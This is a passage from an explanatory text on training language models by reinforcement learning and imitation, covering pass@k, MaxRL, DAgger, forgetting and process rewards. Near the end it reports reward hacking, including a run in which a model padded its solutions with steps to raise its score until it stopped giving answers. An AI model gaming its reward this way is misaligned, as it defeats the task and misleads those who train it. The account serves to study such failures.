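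Developers can also start with easier problems and hope that what the model learns carries over to harder ones. *TailSFT* (2026), a study of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, allows that this can happen but notes that, until it does, the initial success rates determine what the model can learn.

In *self-play*, a game-playing system trains against copies of itself. A beginner who plays a champion loses nearly every time and learns almost nothing from one more loss. A copy is equally strong, which keeps the success rate near 50%, where the reward carries the most information. The copy also improves along with the player, so the difficulty rises without anyone designing harder tasks. A mathematics problem has no opponent, so developers have to match its difficulty to the model in some other way.

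Mid-training is another way to raise the success rate. It can teach the model steps it would almost never have found by trial and error, and reinforcement learning can then make it use them more reliably. Without enough earlier training, even correct rewards may not improve the model, as with Mao and colleagues' early copy of OLMo-2.

The data a model is trained on before reinforcement learning also affects which solutions it ends up with. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers varied the mix of pretraining data. Reinforcement learning tended to concentrate the model's outputs on patterns it had already learned from this data, whichever algorithm or model size they used.

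### Pass@k

If reward can only reinforce what the model sometimes does, reinforcement learning might add no abilities at all and only make existing ones more reliable. To test this, researchers compare models before and after training by *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k samples solves a problem. If each sample succeeds with probability p,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A problem with a 1% success rate has a pass@1 of 1%, a pass@16 of 15% and a pass@256 of 92%. In practice, researchers draw n samples, count the c correct ones, and use

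$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the share of possible sets of k samples that contain no correct answer. One of the four rollouts for 5 + 2 × 3 was correct, and three of the six possible pairs leave it out, so the estimated pass@2 for this problem is 1 − 3/6 = 1/2.

Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k. Suppose the base model solves problem A 30% of the time and problem B 2% of the time, and that after training it solves A 95% of the time and B never. Its average pass@1 rises from 16% to 47.5%, but its average pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 50%.

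In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, drawing up to 1,024 samples per problem. They tested Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion weights and Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics, and other models on programming and on problems with images. The trained models did better with a few samples, but the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-weight base model was about 9 points ahead with 128 samples per problem.

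They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, on 2,000 problems from the Omni-MATH collection, and followed it over time:

| GRPO steps | Training problems: pass@1 | Training problems: pass@256 | Test problems: pass@1 | Test problems: pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

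After step 150, pass@1 rose by another 16 points on the training problems but only 3 points on the test problems, while pass@256 on the test problems fell by more than 4 points. Much of this later drop in pass@256 may therefore come from training too long on a small set of problems. When Yue and colleagues compared six algorithms, three matched or slightly exceeded the base model's pass@256 on the same test problems.

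### Did the base model really solve the problems?

With enough samples, a model can get the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues removed the AIME problems that the model could sometimes answer without any reasoning, then read the solutions to the hardest ones left. The base model had produced at least one valid solution for five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model for four of six. The results were similar on programming problems, where luck is much less likely to produce a right answer because a program has to pass a set of tests.

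The trained model rarely solved a problem that the base model couldn't. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the base model solved 23, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model hadn't solved.

Yue and colleagues also found that the base model gave fairly high probability to the trained model's solutions. They conclude that the trained model's reasoning was already in the base model. But they checked only two problems, and a long solution can be extremely unlikely as a whole even when its average probability per token is high.

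A model trained on solutions by the stronger DeepSeek-R1 did better than its base model at every k. Yue and colleagues take this as evidence that demonstrations can add reasoning that the base model lacks, whereas the reinforcement learning they tested did not. They suggest that because language offers far more possible moves than Go, a model needs its pretraining to find any reward at all, but that the same pretraining keeps it from trying very different approaches. They leave open whether much larger training runs would overcome this.

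### Giving rare successes more weight

Some of the narrowing may come from how much weight training gives each problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average success rate, so an increase from 1% to 2% is worth as much as one from 50% to 51%. Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, propose maximising the average logarithm of the success rate instead. Going from 1% to 2% is then worth as much as going from 50% to 100%. The gradient for one problem becomes

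$$\nabla_\theta \log p = \frac{1}{p}\,\nabla_\theta p = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{k}\,\nabla_\theta\,\text{pass@}k$$

The factor 1/p gives a problem with a 1% success rate a hundred times the weight it has in ordinary reinforcement learning. Expanding the logarithm in powers of the failure rate, 1 − p, gives the sum on the right, so maximising the logarithm improves pass@k for every k. Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term, pass@1.

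Nobody knows p exactly during training, but the method (MaxRL for short) needs only a small change to ordinary reinforcement learning. It divides the summed gradients of the successful rollouts by the number of successes instead of the number of all rollouts. With N rollouts, the result is on average exactly the sum above, cut off after k = N. More rollouts therefore bring the training objective closer to the logarithm, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning they only reduce noise.

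Subtracting a baseline turns this into an advantage, which is the reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by that mean. These are the advantages in a group of 16:

| Successes in the group | Reward minus mean: success / failure | GRPO: success / failure | MaxRL: success / failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no update | no update | no update |
| 1 | +0.94 / −0.06 | +3.87 / −0.26 | +15 / −1 |
| 8 | +0.50 / −0.50 | +1 / −1 | +1 / −1 |
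| 15 | +0.06 / −0.94 | +0.26 / −3.87 | +0.07 / −1 |

GRPO also gives extra weight to rare successes, though less than MaxRL does, and it gives the same extra weight to nearly solved problems. Tajwar and colleagues suspect that weighting nearly solved problems this way contributes to the fall in pass@k when the training set contains many easy problems. MaxRL provides no learning signal when every attempt in a group fails.

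The first test of MaxRL was on image classification, where a learner can also train directly on the correct labels. Ordinary reinforcement learning, given only a right-or-wrong reward for its guess, started with a low success rate and made almost no progress. With enough guesses per image, MaxRL performed almost as well as training on the labels.

On a million computer-generated mazes, MaxRL with 4 rollouts per maze did better than ordinary reinforcement learning with 128, and MaxRL with 16 did better than GRPO with 128.

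Tajwar and colleagues next tested long training on few problems, training a model with 360 million weights on GSM8K for up to 50 passes through the data. GRPO reached its best pass@1 after about 10 passes, and its pass@k fell far below the base model's. MaxRL was slower at first but overtook GRPO after about 30 passes and kept improving. Its pass@k was above the base model's for much of the run.

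The researchers also trained Qwen3 base models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion weights for 1,000 steps on about 50,000 mathematics problems. MaxRL achieved higher pass@k than both the base model and GRPO in seven of the eight combinations of model and benchmark. When a perfect checker picked out the correct answers, MaxRL used samples 2.3 to 19.2 times as efficiently as GRPO.

Giving more weight to rare successes isn't always better. *RL2ML* (Zheng, 2026) analyses a family of objectives that weight each problem by p<sup>−γ</sup>, where p is the model's success rate on that problem. Setting γ = 0 gives ordinary reinforcement learning, and γ = 1 maximises the logarithm of the success rate. Under MaxRL, a group with one success moves the model as far on average as a group with eight, but the direction depends on one rollout instead of an average over eight, so its variance is eight times as high.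 Zheng argues that the best γ depends on this noise, on how easily training can change each problem's success rate, and on the score the developers care about. In some cases, the best γ is below 1.

### Does the base model set a limit?

The lock shows that the base model's success rate need not be a permanent limit. A learner that begins with random digits opens it once in 10 billion tries, yet a good curriculum lets it learn the whole combination from rewards alone. Each success changes the model, so solutions it almost never produced before become likely enough to find. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) defends this view for language models.

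Clay and colleagues argue that the limit applies only to sparse rewards, such as a single 0 or 1. They report that models can learn behaviour they had almost never produced if the reward gives accurate partial credit, such as for text closer to the film quotation. But they designed these rewards for one known target, which is much easier than designing them for problems in general.

Training can also lose good answers that the base model could produce. Huang and colleagues prove that this *coverage collapse* can happen even without sampling noise. In their example, the base model needs at most six attempts on average to find the best answer. Ordinary policy-gradient training makes that answer exponentially rare while the average reward keeps rising, and then takes exponentially long to recover it.

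Suppose a model gives the best answer, worth 1, with probability 0.2, and a decent answer, worth 0.9, with probability 0.6. The remaining probability is spread thinly over many worthless answers, so the average reward is 0.74. If the model keeps a separate score for each answer, a policy gradient changes each score in proportion to the answer's probability times its advantage. That is 0.2 × 0.26 = 0.052 for the best answer and 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.096 for the decent one. The decent answer's score rises more because the model already gives that answer more often, and the best answer's probability falls slightly as a result.

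With rewards of 0 and 1 on a single problem, the average reward is the success rate, so it can't rise while coverage gets worse. With many problems, the average reward can rise while coverage gets worse, as in the example of A and B, because the model uses the same weights for all of them.

Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the base model, but Huang and colleagues show that this doesn't prevent the collapse. A penalty weak enough to allow large improvements is also too weak to protect the best answers. They recommend a strong penalty for moving away from a reference copy, and regularly replacing that copy with the current model so that the model can move a long way in small steps.

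Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards*, found that a fixed reference copy can hold training back considerably. Their method averaged 46.6% over five mathematics benchmarks when they regularly replaced the copy, and 33.0% when they kept it fixed. We can't tell from these scores whether the model learned to solve new problems.

The results from 2026 are hard to reconcile with the claim that reinforcement learning inevitably narrows what a model can do, but they give less support to the claim that it adds abilities the base model lacked. A model can beat its base at pass@256 by raising success rates from 0.1% to 1%, which makes rare solutions more common without creating new ones. Whether that counts as a new ability is partly a matter of definition. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would eventually produce a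 correct proof, so saying that the base model could already solve a problem means little without a limit on the number of attempts. If a developer can run only 100 attempts, raising the chance of a solution from one in a million to one in ten is useful, even if the base model could in principle have found it.

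## What imitation can and cannot teach

A demonstration gives the model a complete path to an answer that it might almost never find by itself. Watching the owner open the ten-dial lock replaces billions of tries. But the model sees only one path and has to work out why each step is there.

The worked answer "Multiply first: 2 × 3 = 6. Then 5 + 6 = 11" to the problem 5 + 2 × 3 supplies a target for the intermediate result as well as the final one. It doesn't show that the wording, such as "Then" instead of "Next", is optional while the 6 is not. Nor does it show how to continue after writing "5 + 2 = 7", because the demonstrator never made that mistake. A demonstration may also omit steps that the demonstrator did in her head or on a calculator. If a solution states only that 347 × 286 = 99,242, the model has no working to copy and may learn little more than to write a number of about the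 right size.

### How small errors add up

In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out how much a learner's performance can suffer if it has never seen its own mistakes corrected. Suppose a task takes T steps, each with a loss between 0 and 1. A learner copies an expert, and in the situations the expert visits, it picks a wrong action with a small average probability e.

1. Until its first mistake, the learner is in the same situations as the expert. The chance that the first mistake happens at step t is therefore at most e<sub>t</sub>, its error rate at that step on the expert's path.
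2. After the mistake, the learner may be in situations that no demonstration covers. In the worst case, it gets all the remaining steps wrong, so the mistake costs T − t + 1.
3. The error rates e<sub>t</sub> add up to eT, so the total extra cost is at most

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t\,(T-t+1)\;\le\; T\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t \;=\; eT^2$$

With an error rate of one in a thousand at every step, the expected costs are:

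| Steps (T) | Each mistake costs one step | The learner never recovers | Upper bound, eT² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.055 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that the number of mistakes can grow with T². They cite a formula for a sequence-prediction problem that fits a case where each output depends on the one before, so one mistake makes all later outputs wrong until a second mistake flips them back. For small e, the formula gives about eT²/2 mistakes.

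A language model that corrects its own mistake, for example by writing "No, multiplication comes first", does better than this worst case. But perfect demonstrations contain no such corrections, so the model must have learned to make them elsewhere.

### Asking the expert about the learner's own mistakes

Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger ("dataset aggregation"), a method that collects the missing examples. The learner first trains on ordinary demonstrations and then attempts the task itself. For every situation the learner reached, the expert writes down what she would have done. The learner adds these answers to all its earlier data, trains again and makes new attempts. If it writes "5 + 2 = 7", the expert can now show it how to continue.

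The error rate e now refers to situations that the learner itself reaches. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. To bound the learner's extra cost, imagine handing the last step over to the expert, then the last two steps, and so on until the expert does everything. Each additional step handed over saves at most u times the chance that the learner would have got it wrong, so

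$$\text{extra cost}\;\le\; u\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t \;=\; uTe$$

If the expert can correct any mistake within a few steps, u is small and the bound grows only in proportion to T. If one mistake can ruin the whole task, u may be as large as T, and the bound is eT² again.

DAgger also needs a lot of the expert's time, since the number of rounds in the guarantee grows roughly with uT. Its e may also be higher than before, because the learner has to copy the expert in a wider range of situations. With language models, a stronger model can serve as the expert.

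### When the length of the task drops out

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the eT² bound is often too pessimistic for the loss that language models use. The same average error rate can come from errors spread evenly, so that nearly every long attempt contains one, or from errors concentrated in a few attempts, with the rest perfect. The old analysis assumes the worst about both the error rate and how the errors are distributed, but the two worst cases needn't occur together.

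Foster and his co-authors instead consider the probability q that the learner departs from the expert anywhere in an attempt. If the total reward for an attempt is between 0 and R, the learner loses at most Rq. The SFT loss is the surprisal of the whole demonstration, so making it small also limits q. Suppose the learner chooses among |Π| possible policies after seeing n demonstrations. If the expert's policy is one of them and always picks the same action in the same situation, then with probability at least 1 − δ

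$$\text{lost reward}\;\le\; \frac{8R\,\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The bound doesn't depend on the length T. With an outcome reward of 0 or 1, a million possible policies and δ = 5%, about 1,400 demonstrations are enough to bring the loss down to 0.1, whether each has ten steps or ten thousand.

The result holds only if the learner uses the same weights at every step, as language models do. Otherwise the number of possible policies grows with T. If every step can earn a reward of up to 1, then R = T and the loss grows in proportion to T. In that case, even a learner that can ask the expert during training can't do better in general. If the expert acts partly at random, the loss shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, so cutting it tenfold takes a hundred times as many demonstrations.

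For language models, the most doubtful assumption is that the learner could copy the expert exactly. A model can't reproduce a human's calculator or unwritten notes from the text alone. Some error then remains however many demonstrations it sees, and the shortfall in performance may again grow with T. Asking the expert can help a lot. Foster and colleagues construct a two-step task in which the expert's first step is very hard to imitate, but any mistake is easy to fix at the second step. A learner that can ask about its mistakes needs only a few episodes, while a pure imitator needs more demonstrations as the first step gets more complicated.

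In the experiments, the imitator had the same architecture as the expert, so it could in principle copy the expert exactly. Longer episodes did not noticeably increase the loss in a walking simulation or an Atari game, but they did when a small language model had to close open brackets in the right order, because longer strings needed a more complicated expert.

### Answers the model does not know

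John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Yoav Goldberg, a language-processing researcher at Bar-Ilan University, argued in 2023 that imitation can teach a model to make things up. Suppose a demonstrator looks up the year an obscure composer died and writes it as the answer. If the model learned this fact in pretraining, SFT teaches it to give the answer when asked. If it didn't, SFT can make it memorise the date, but also teaches it a general habit of answering such questions with a confident, specific year. The model carries that habit over to questions about other composers, where the memorised date is no help.

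Demonstrating "I don't know" can create the opposite problem by teaching the model to withhold facts it knows. The demonstrator can't avoid both errors, because she doesn't know what the model knows.

In reinforcement learning the model gives its own answers, so the rewards depend on what it knows. Suppose a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs c. If the model is right with probability p, answering is worth it when

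$$p - c\,(1-p) > 0, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

Suppose a model earns 1 point for a right answer, loses 3 for a wrong one, and gets 0 for saying "I don't know". It should then answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. This works only if the model can internally distinguish facts it knows from guesses. Without the penalty, wrong answers and "I don't know" both earn 0, so guessing is never worse than admitting ignorance, and reinforcement learning, like imitation, encourages the model to make things up.

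Developers can also fix the problem while still training by imitation. They can ask the model each question several times and use "I don't know" as the demonstration only for questions it keeps getting wrong. This still requires checking the model's answers to find out which questions it can answer, which the demonstrator didn't know.

There is less direct evidence for this argument than one might expect. In *RLSR*, Wang, Wong and Belkin (2025) fine-tuned three models on 100,000 demonstrations and tested them on TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The fine-tuning lowered the score of a 7-billion-weight Qwen model from 56.4% to 48.9% and that of a 32-billion-weight one from 57.8% to 48.6%, but raised the score of an 8-billion-weight Llama model from 45.2% to 49.2%. Repeating a misconception is also different from inventing a date, and a proper test would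 first separate the facts a model knows from those it doesn't, which this experiment didn't do.

### Reward as imitation of one's own successes

Reinforcement learning is closer to imitation than it looks. Take the policy gradient with rewards of 0 and 1 and no baseline, for a problem with success rate p. The failures drop out, leaving

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big] = p\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\;\big|\;R(y)=1\big]$$

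The average on the right is the direction SFT would move the model if the demonstrations were its own successful rollouts. So this kind of reinforcement learning amounts to sampling from the model, discarding the failures and fine-tuning on the rest. The factor p appears because problems with more successes supply more examples. Keeping only one success per problem removes this factor, so the average update follows the gradient of log p, as in MaxRL.

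The two methods are identical only while the rollouts are fresh. An inequality behind Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, helps to show what happens afterwards. Let π<sub>0</sub> be the model that wrote the stored rollouts and c its success rate. For any positive number v, v ≥ 1 + ln v, so the success rate of the current model is

$$p(\theta) = c\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{stored successes}}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right] \;\ge\; c\left(1+\mathbb{E}_{\text{stored successes}}\left[\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]\right)$$

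Fine-tuning on the stored successes raises the right-hand side. At the start, the two sides have the same value and slope. As the model moves away from π<sub>0</sub>, the right-hand side becomes a worse guide to the success rate. Drawing new rollouts makes the two sides equal again at the current model.

In practice, then, reinforcement learning differs from ordinary SFT in using fresh samples from the model and, once there is a baseline, in pushing down failures. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, tested which of these matters for how much a model forgets. They trained a 3-billion-weight Qwen model on chemistry questions in four ways:

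| Source of the text | Successes only | Successes and failures |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh samples from the model | policy gradient with rewards 0 and 1: little forgetting | GRPO: little forgetting |
| Fixed data from outside | SFT: more forgetting | SimPO, which compares good and bad responses: more forgetting |

The two methods that used fresh samples also reached higher accuracy on the new task. In this test, fine-tuning on fresh successes performed about as well as GRPO, which counts against the July 2026 blog post's claim that such fine-tuning works less well. The result also fits the theory, because a baseline doesn't change the average direction of an update computed from fresh samples, and raising the probability of successes necessarily lowers that of failures.

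Failures can still make training more efficient. At a success rate of 90%, training only on successes gets at most 0.14 bits from an average attempt, while using the failures as well gets up to 0.47 bits. Results from one task with a small model can't show how often this matters.

Imitating past successes can even make a model worse if it is learning several tasks at once. *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that label each attempt with whatever it achieved, as Hindsight Experience Replay does, and then imitate the attempt as a way of achieving that result.

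Suppose a learner attempts goals A and B equally often. Action a reaches A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, and action b does the reverse. The learner already uses the better action for each goal, so it succeeds 60% of the time. If we relabel every attempt with the goal it reached, 60% of the attempts labeled A used action a and 40% used action b. A learner that imitates these attempts will use the worse action 40% of the time, and its success rate will fall to 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%.

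That is a loss of 13%, about the same as in the paper's own example. The harm comes from mixing attempts at different goals, so more data or a bigger model wouldn't help. Eysenbach and colleagues show that the procedure reaches the best policy if the learner pursues only one goal while collecting data and each update is exact.

### Does reward generalise better?

The best-known comparison is *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), which trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama vision model on two tasks, each with a text version and an image version. In a card game, the model had to combine the numbers on four cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training and as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, and the prompt always stated the rule. In a navigation task, the model trained with compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right" in the test.

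SFT and reinforcement learning started from the same fine-tuned checkpoint and used equal amounts of computation. These are the scores under the changed rules:

| Task | Before | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text (per step) | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images (per step) | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

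When the rules stayed the same but the images changed, the pattern was similar. Before training on routes in New York, a model scored 16.7% on routes in other cities. It scored 77.8% after reinforcement learning and 11.1% after SFT.

Neither the demonstrations nor the rewards showed whether the model should read the rule or always treat a king as 10, since both approaches gave the right answer in training. But the model wrote its own rollouts in reinforcement learning, so if it was already reading the rule, reinforcement learning didn't discourage it from doing so.

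In reinforcement learning, the model also received written comments from the checker and could revise its answer, so the comparison isn't only between rewards and demonstrations. On the text version of the card game, allowing ten rounds of checking improved the score under the changed rule by 6.0 points, while a single round improved it by only 0.5. Much of the advantage in that game may therefore come from practice at revising. When Chu and colleagues skipped the initial SFT, reinforcement learning failed because the model gave rambling answers that the checker couldn't grade.

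Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, returned to the text version of the card game and followed the scores during training. Under the changed rule, performance peaked early in SFT and then fell, even as performance under the original rule kept improving:

| Model | Best score during SFT | End of SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 11 billion weights | 17.5% | 9.0% | 15.4% |
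| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | 19.7% | 17.1% | 19.7% |

On this evidence, reinforcement learning mostly restored what too much SFT had destroyed, and neither model ended up above its earlier peak. After very long SFT, reinforcement learning could no longer fully restore what was lost. Chu and his co-authors also found that it couldn't restore the performance of an overtrained checkpoint.

These figures should be treated with caution because the paper is a draft that still contains drafting notes. The paper reports that Llama recovered 85% of its drop, but the scores give 75%. The percentages are consistent with a test of 234 hands. If so, Qwen's entire drop and recovery amount to six hands. Llama's drop of about 20 hands is harder to attribute to chance, and it suggests that comparing reinforcement learning with the last SFT checkpoint, instead of the best one, exaggerates the difference.

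### Forgetting

Training on a new task can damage abilities the model already had. To compare the two methods fairly, Shenfeld and his co-authors trained dozens of models with different settings and looked at the best trade-offs each method could achieve. They trained the Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry or tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They tested the language models on six older benchmarks and the robot on opening and closing drawers.

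Reinforcement learning improved performance on the new tasks with almost no loss on the old ones, using a reward of 0 or 1 and no added penalty for moving away from the original model. Supervised fine-tuning also improved performance on the new tasks, but it caused substantial forgetting, most of all in mathematics.

To find out why, Shenfeld and colleagues ran a much smaller experiment. A network had to label handwritten digits by whether they were even or odd, and any even digit counted as a correct label for an even one. If the network already labels a 4 as "4", rewarding correct answers leaves that label unchanged. Training on a data set that labels every even digit "0" forces the network to switch to "0", even though "4" was also correct.

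Forgetting in this experiment depended on how far the outputs on the new task had moved, as measured by the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*:

$$D(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi) = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\,\log_2\frac{\pi_0(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

The KL divergence D<sub>KL</sub>(π<sub>0</sub> ‖ π) is the average extra surprisal, in bits, for someone who expects outputs from the new model π when they come from the original model π<sub>0</sub>. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 34% to 58% for measures of how much the weights had changed. For the language models, it explained 71%.

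The formula for the worth of a demonstration helps explain why fresh samples keep this distance small. If a model succeeds with probability p, the nearest model that always succeeds drops the failures and keeps the successes in their original proportions. It is log<sub>2</sub>(1/p) bits away, or 3 bits at a success rate of 1/8. A model that learns to reproduce one particular demonstration moves by that demonstration's full surprisal, which may be several hundred bits. This calculation uses the divergence in the other direction, D(π‖π<sub>0</sub>), which predicted forgetting nearly as well (93%) in the digit experiment.

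SFT can cause as little forgetting as reinforcement learning if the demonstrations are close to what the model would have written. In the digit experiment, SFT on the fully correct labels nearest to the model's own predictions caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. SFT on outputs from a network trained by reinforcement learning matched that network's trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting. The advantage of reinforcement learning came from the data the model trained on, not from the use of rewards as such. Whether this holds for the largest models is unknown.

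### Repairing imitation

If SFT does harm by forcing the model towards text to which it assigns low probability, developers can give unlikely tokens less weight in the loss. Wu and colleagues do this by multiplying each token's loss by its current probability p. The gradient of ln p is ∇p/p, so multiplying by p leaves ∇p. A token with a probability of 1/100 then contributes a gradient one hundredth as large as in ordinary SFT.

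On five mathematics benchmarks, this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score from 21.3% to 37.2%, while ordinary SFT raised it to 23.6%. Llama-3.1-8B's score rose from 1.0% to 11.0%, compared with 6.3% for SFT, so the benefit isn't confined to Qwen.

But an unlikely token may also be the very thing the model needs to learn. Zhu and his co-authors tested the method on medical knowledge as well as mathematics. They also tried adding a small penalty, or anchor, for KL divergence from the original model. With 10,000 training examples, the average scores were:

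| Training | Medical questions (LLaMA-2-7B) | Mathematics (Qwen2.5-7B) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.4% | 12.6% |
| SFT | 33.4% | 16.7% |
| SFT with anchor | 31.0% | 16.8% |
| Weighted by probability | 29.2% | 27.8% |
| Weighted, with anchor | 42.0% | 28.8% |

Weighting by probability made the model worse at medicine than before training. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to drift, because the method keeps strengthening whatever is already likely and so concentrates on fewer and fewer examples. The anchor limits the drift, but it helps only when combined with the weighting. With 100,000 medical examples, however, weighting alone beat SFT, 38.1% to 35.7%, so the harm may be greatest when data is scarce.

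Choosing better examples is another option. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes filtering the data used to train models that process images and text. It also notes that SFT on a stronger model's outputs sometimes matches or beats reinforcement learning, particularly for fairly small models.

A demonstration can also serve as the standard for a reward. Wang and colleagues had a model write eight responses to each prompt and rewarded each response according to how close its meaning was to the human response, as judged by a second model. Trained this way, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model won 26.3% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended instruction following, compared with 21.0% after SFT. Doing SFT first and then adding the similarity reward raised the win rate to 30.7%. SFT did better on a programming test, where a response can be close in meaning to a correct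 program and still not work.

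## Giving more feedback per attempt

Rewards contain little detail and demonstrations come from somebody else, so researchers have tried several ways of giving detailed feedback on the model's own attempts. These all require a source of extra information, such as a person, another model, an error message or more computation.

### Marking the steps

A *process reward* scores each step of a solution, either in addition to its result or instead of it. The scores usually come from a *process reward model*, a language model trained on labelled examples to judge whether a step is right.

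In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) asked people to find the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions to GSM8K problems. A major mistake was a false statement, or a step that the solution would have to undo to reach the right answer. Steps before the mistake counted as correct, and the mistake and every step after it counted as incorrect, which gave 9,856 labels.

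These labels contain far fewer than 9,856 bits, because one mark fixes all the labels of a solution. If a solution has S steps, the first mistake can be in any of S places or absent, so the mark carries at most

$$\log_2(S+1)\text{ bits}$$

For an average solution of about six steps, that is just under 3 bits, compared with at most 1 bit for an outcome reward.

Uesato and colleagues also counted imitation of human solutions as process feedback, because those solutions show the steps. They trained a 70-billion-weight model in several ways, sampled 96 solutions per problem and let a reward model choose among them:

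| Training | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the final answer | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Reward from a model that predicts the final result | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Human solutions | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions, then process rewards | 12.9% | 3.8% |
| Human solutions, then reward from a model that predicts the final result | 12.7% | 3.4% |

When a majority vote replaced the reward model, rewarding final answers and imitating human solutions gave almost the same error rate, 23.5% and 22.3%. The two methods differed more clearly in the reasoning behind right answers. Even there, step labels did no better than predictions of the final result once the model had learned from human solutions. The raters also disagreed a lot about which steps were faulty. The 12.4% figure falls to 2.1% if both raters must object to a step, and rises to 22.8% if one objection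 is enough.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, collected far more labels on harder problems. People marked 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral. A process reward model trained on these labels picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 MATH problems. On recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions per question to choose from, it scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a model trained on final answers and 61.3% for a majority vote.

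The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a smaller comparison on identical ones, using their large process reward model in place of human labellers. Step labels produced the better reward model at every data set size. Labelling was also about 2.6 times as efficient when it focused on wrong solutions that the current reward model rated highly, because the model learned more from them.

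None of this work tested process rewards for training the model that writes the solutions. Lightman and colleagues deliberately left that model unchanged and used the scores only to choose among finished solutions.

DeepSeek did try process rewards for training while developing R1, and dropped them. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives three reasons:

1. It is hard to define what counts as one step in general reasoning.
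2. It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and human labelling doesn't scale.
3. A learned judge leads to reward hacking, in which the model raises its score without getting better at the task. Retraining the judge to prevent this takes more computation and complicates the whole process.

DeepSeek still found process reward models good at ranking finished answers, and cautions that its failure doesn't show that the approach can't work.

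Gernitis's runs with a reward for each step show how the third problem can arise. The scores came from an open process reward model that had no access to the right answers. Accuracy rose from 37.5% to about 48% within 40 training steps and then fell to zero by step 80. The training procedure added up the scores of all the remaining steps in a solution, so the model being trained could increase its total reward by writing more steps. Eventually it used all 1,536 tokens it was allowed on reasoning and never gave an answer. Splitting solutions at every line break made this worse because it divided ordinary solutions into many steps.

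Step labels no longer have to come from people. One common method, Math-Shepherd, has a model finish the solution several times from each step and checks how often it reaches the right answer. Labelling a ten-step solution with eight completions per step takes 80 extra partial rollouts. If the model succeeds 1% of the time from a good step, there is a 92% chance that all eight completions fail and the step looks bad. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) combines a judgement of the step itself with the result of a completion, so the step's label doesn't depend entirely on what follows it.

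Other recent work tries to make the judge more reliable. *ScalePRM* (2025) trains process reward models without known answers by using more computation for verification, and in one version the judge writes out its reasons before each verdict. *VeriGate* (2026) warns against using a learned judge as the main reward and uses a verifier to control when step-level supervision applies. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces the judge with a program that checks each operation against its declared input and output types. This check is hard to fool, but it doesn't measure whether a valid operation was a sensible choice. The best-supported use of process reward models is still choosing among finished solutions.

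### Predicting the result early

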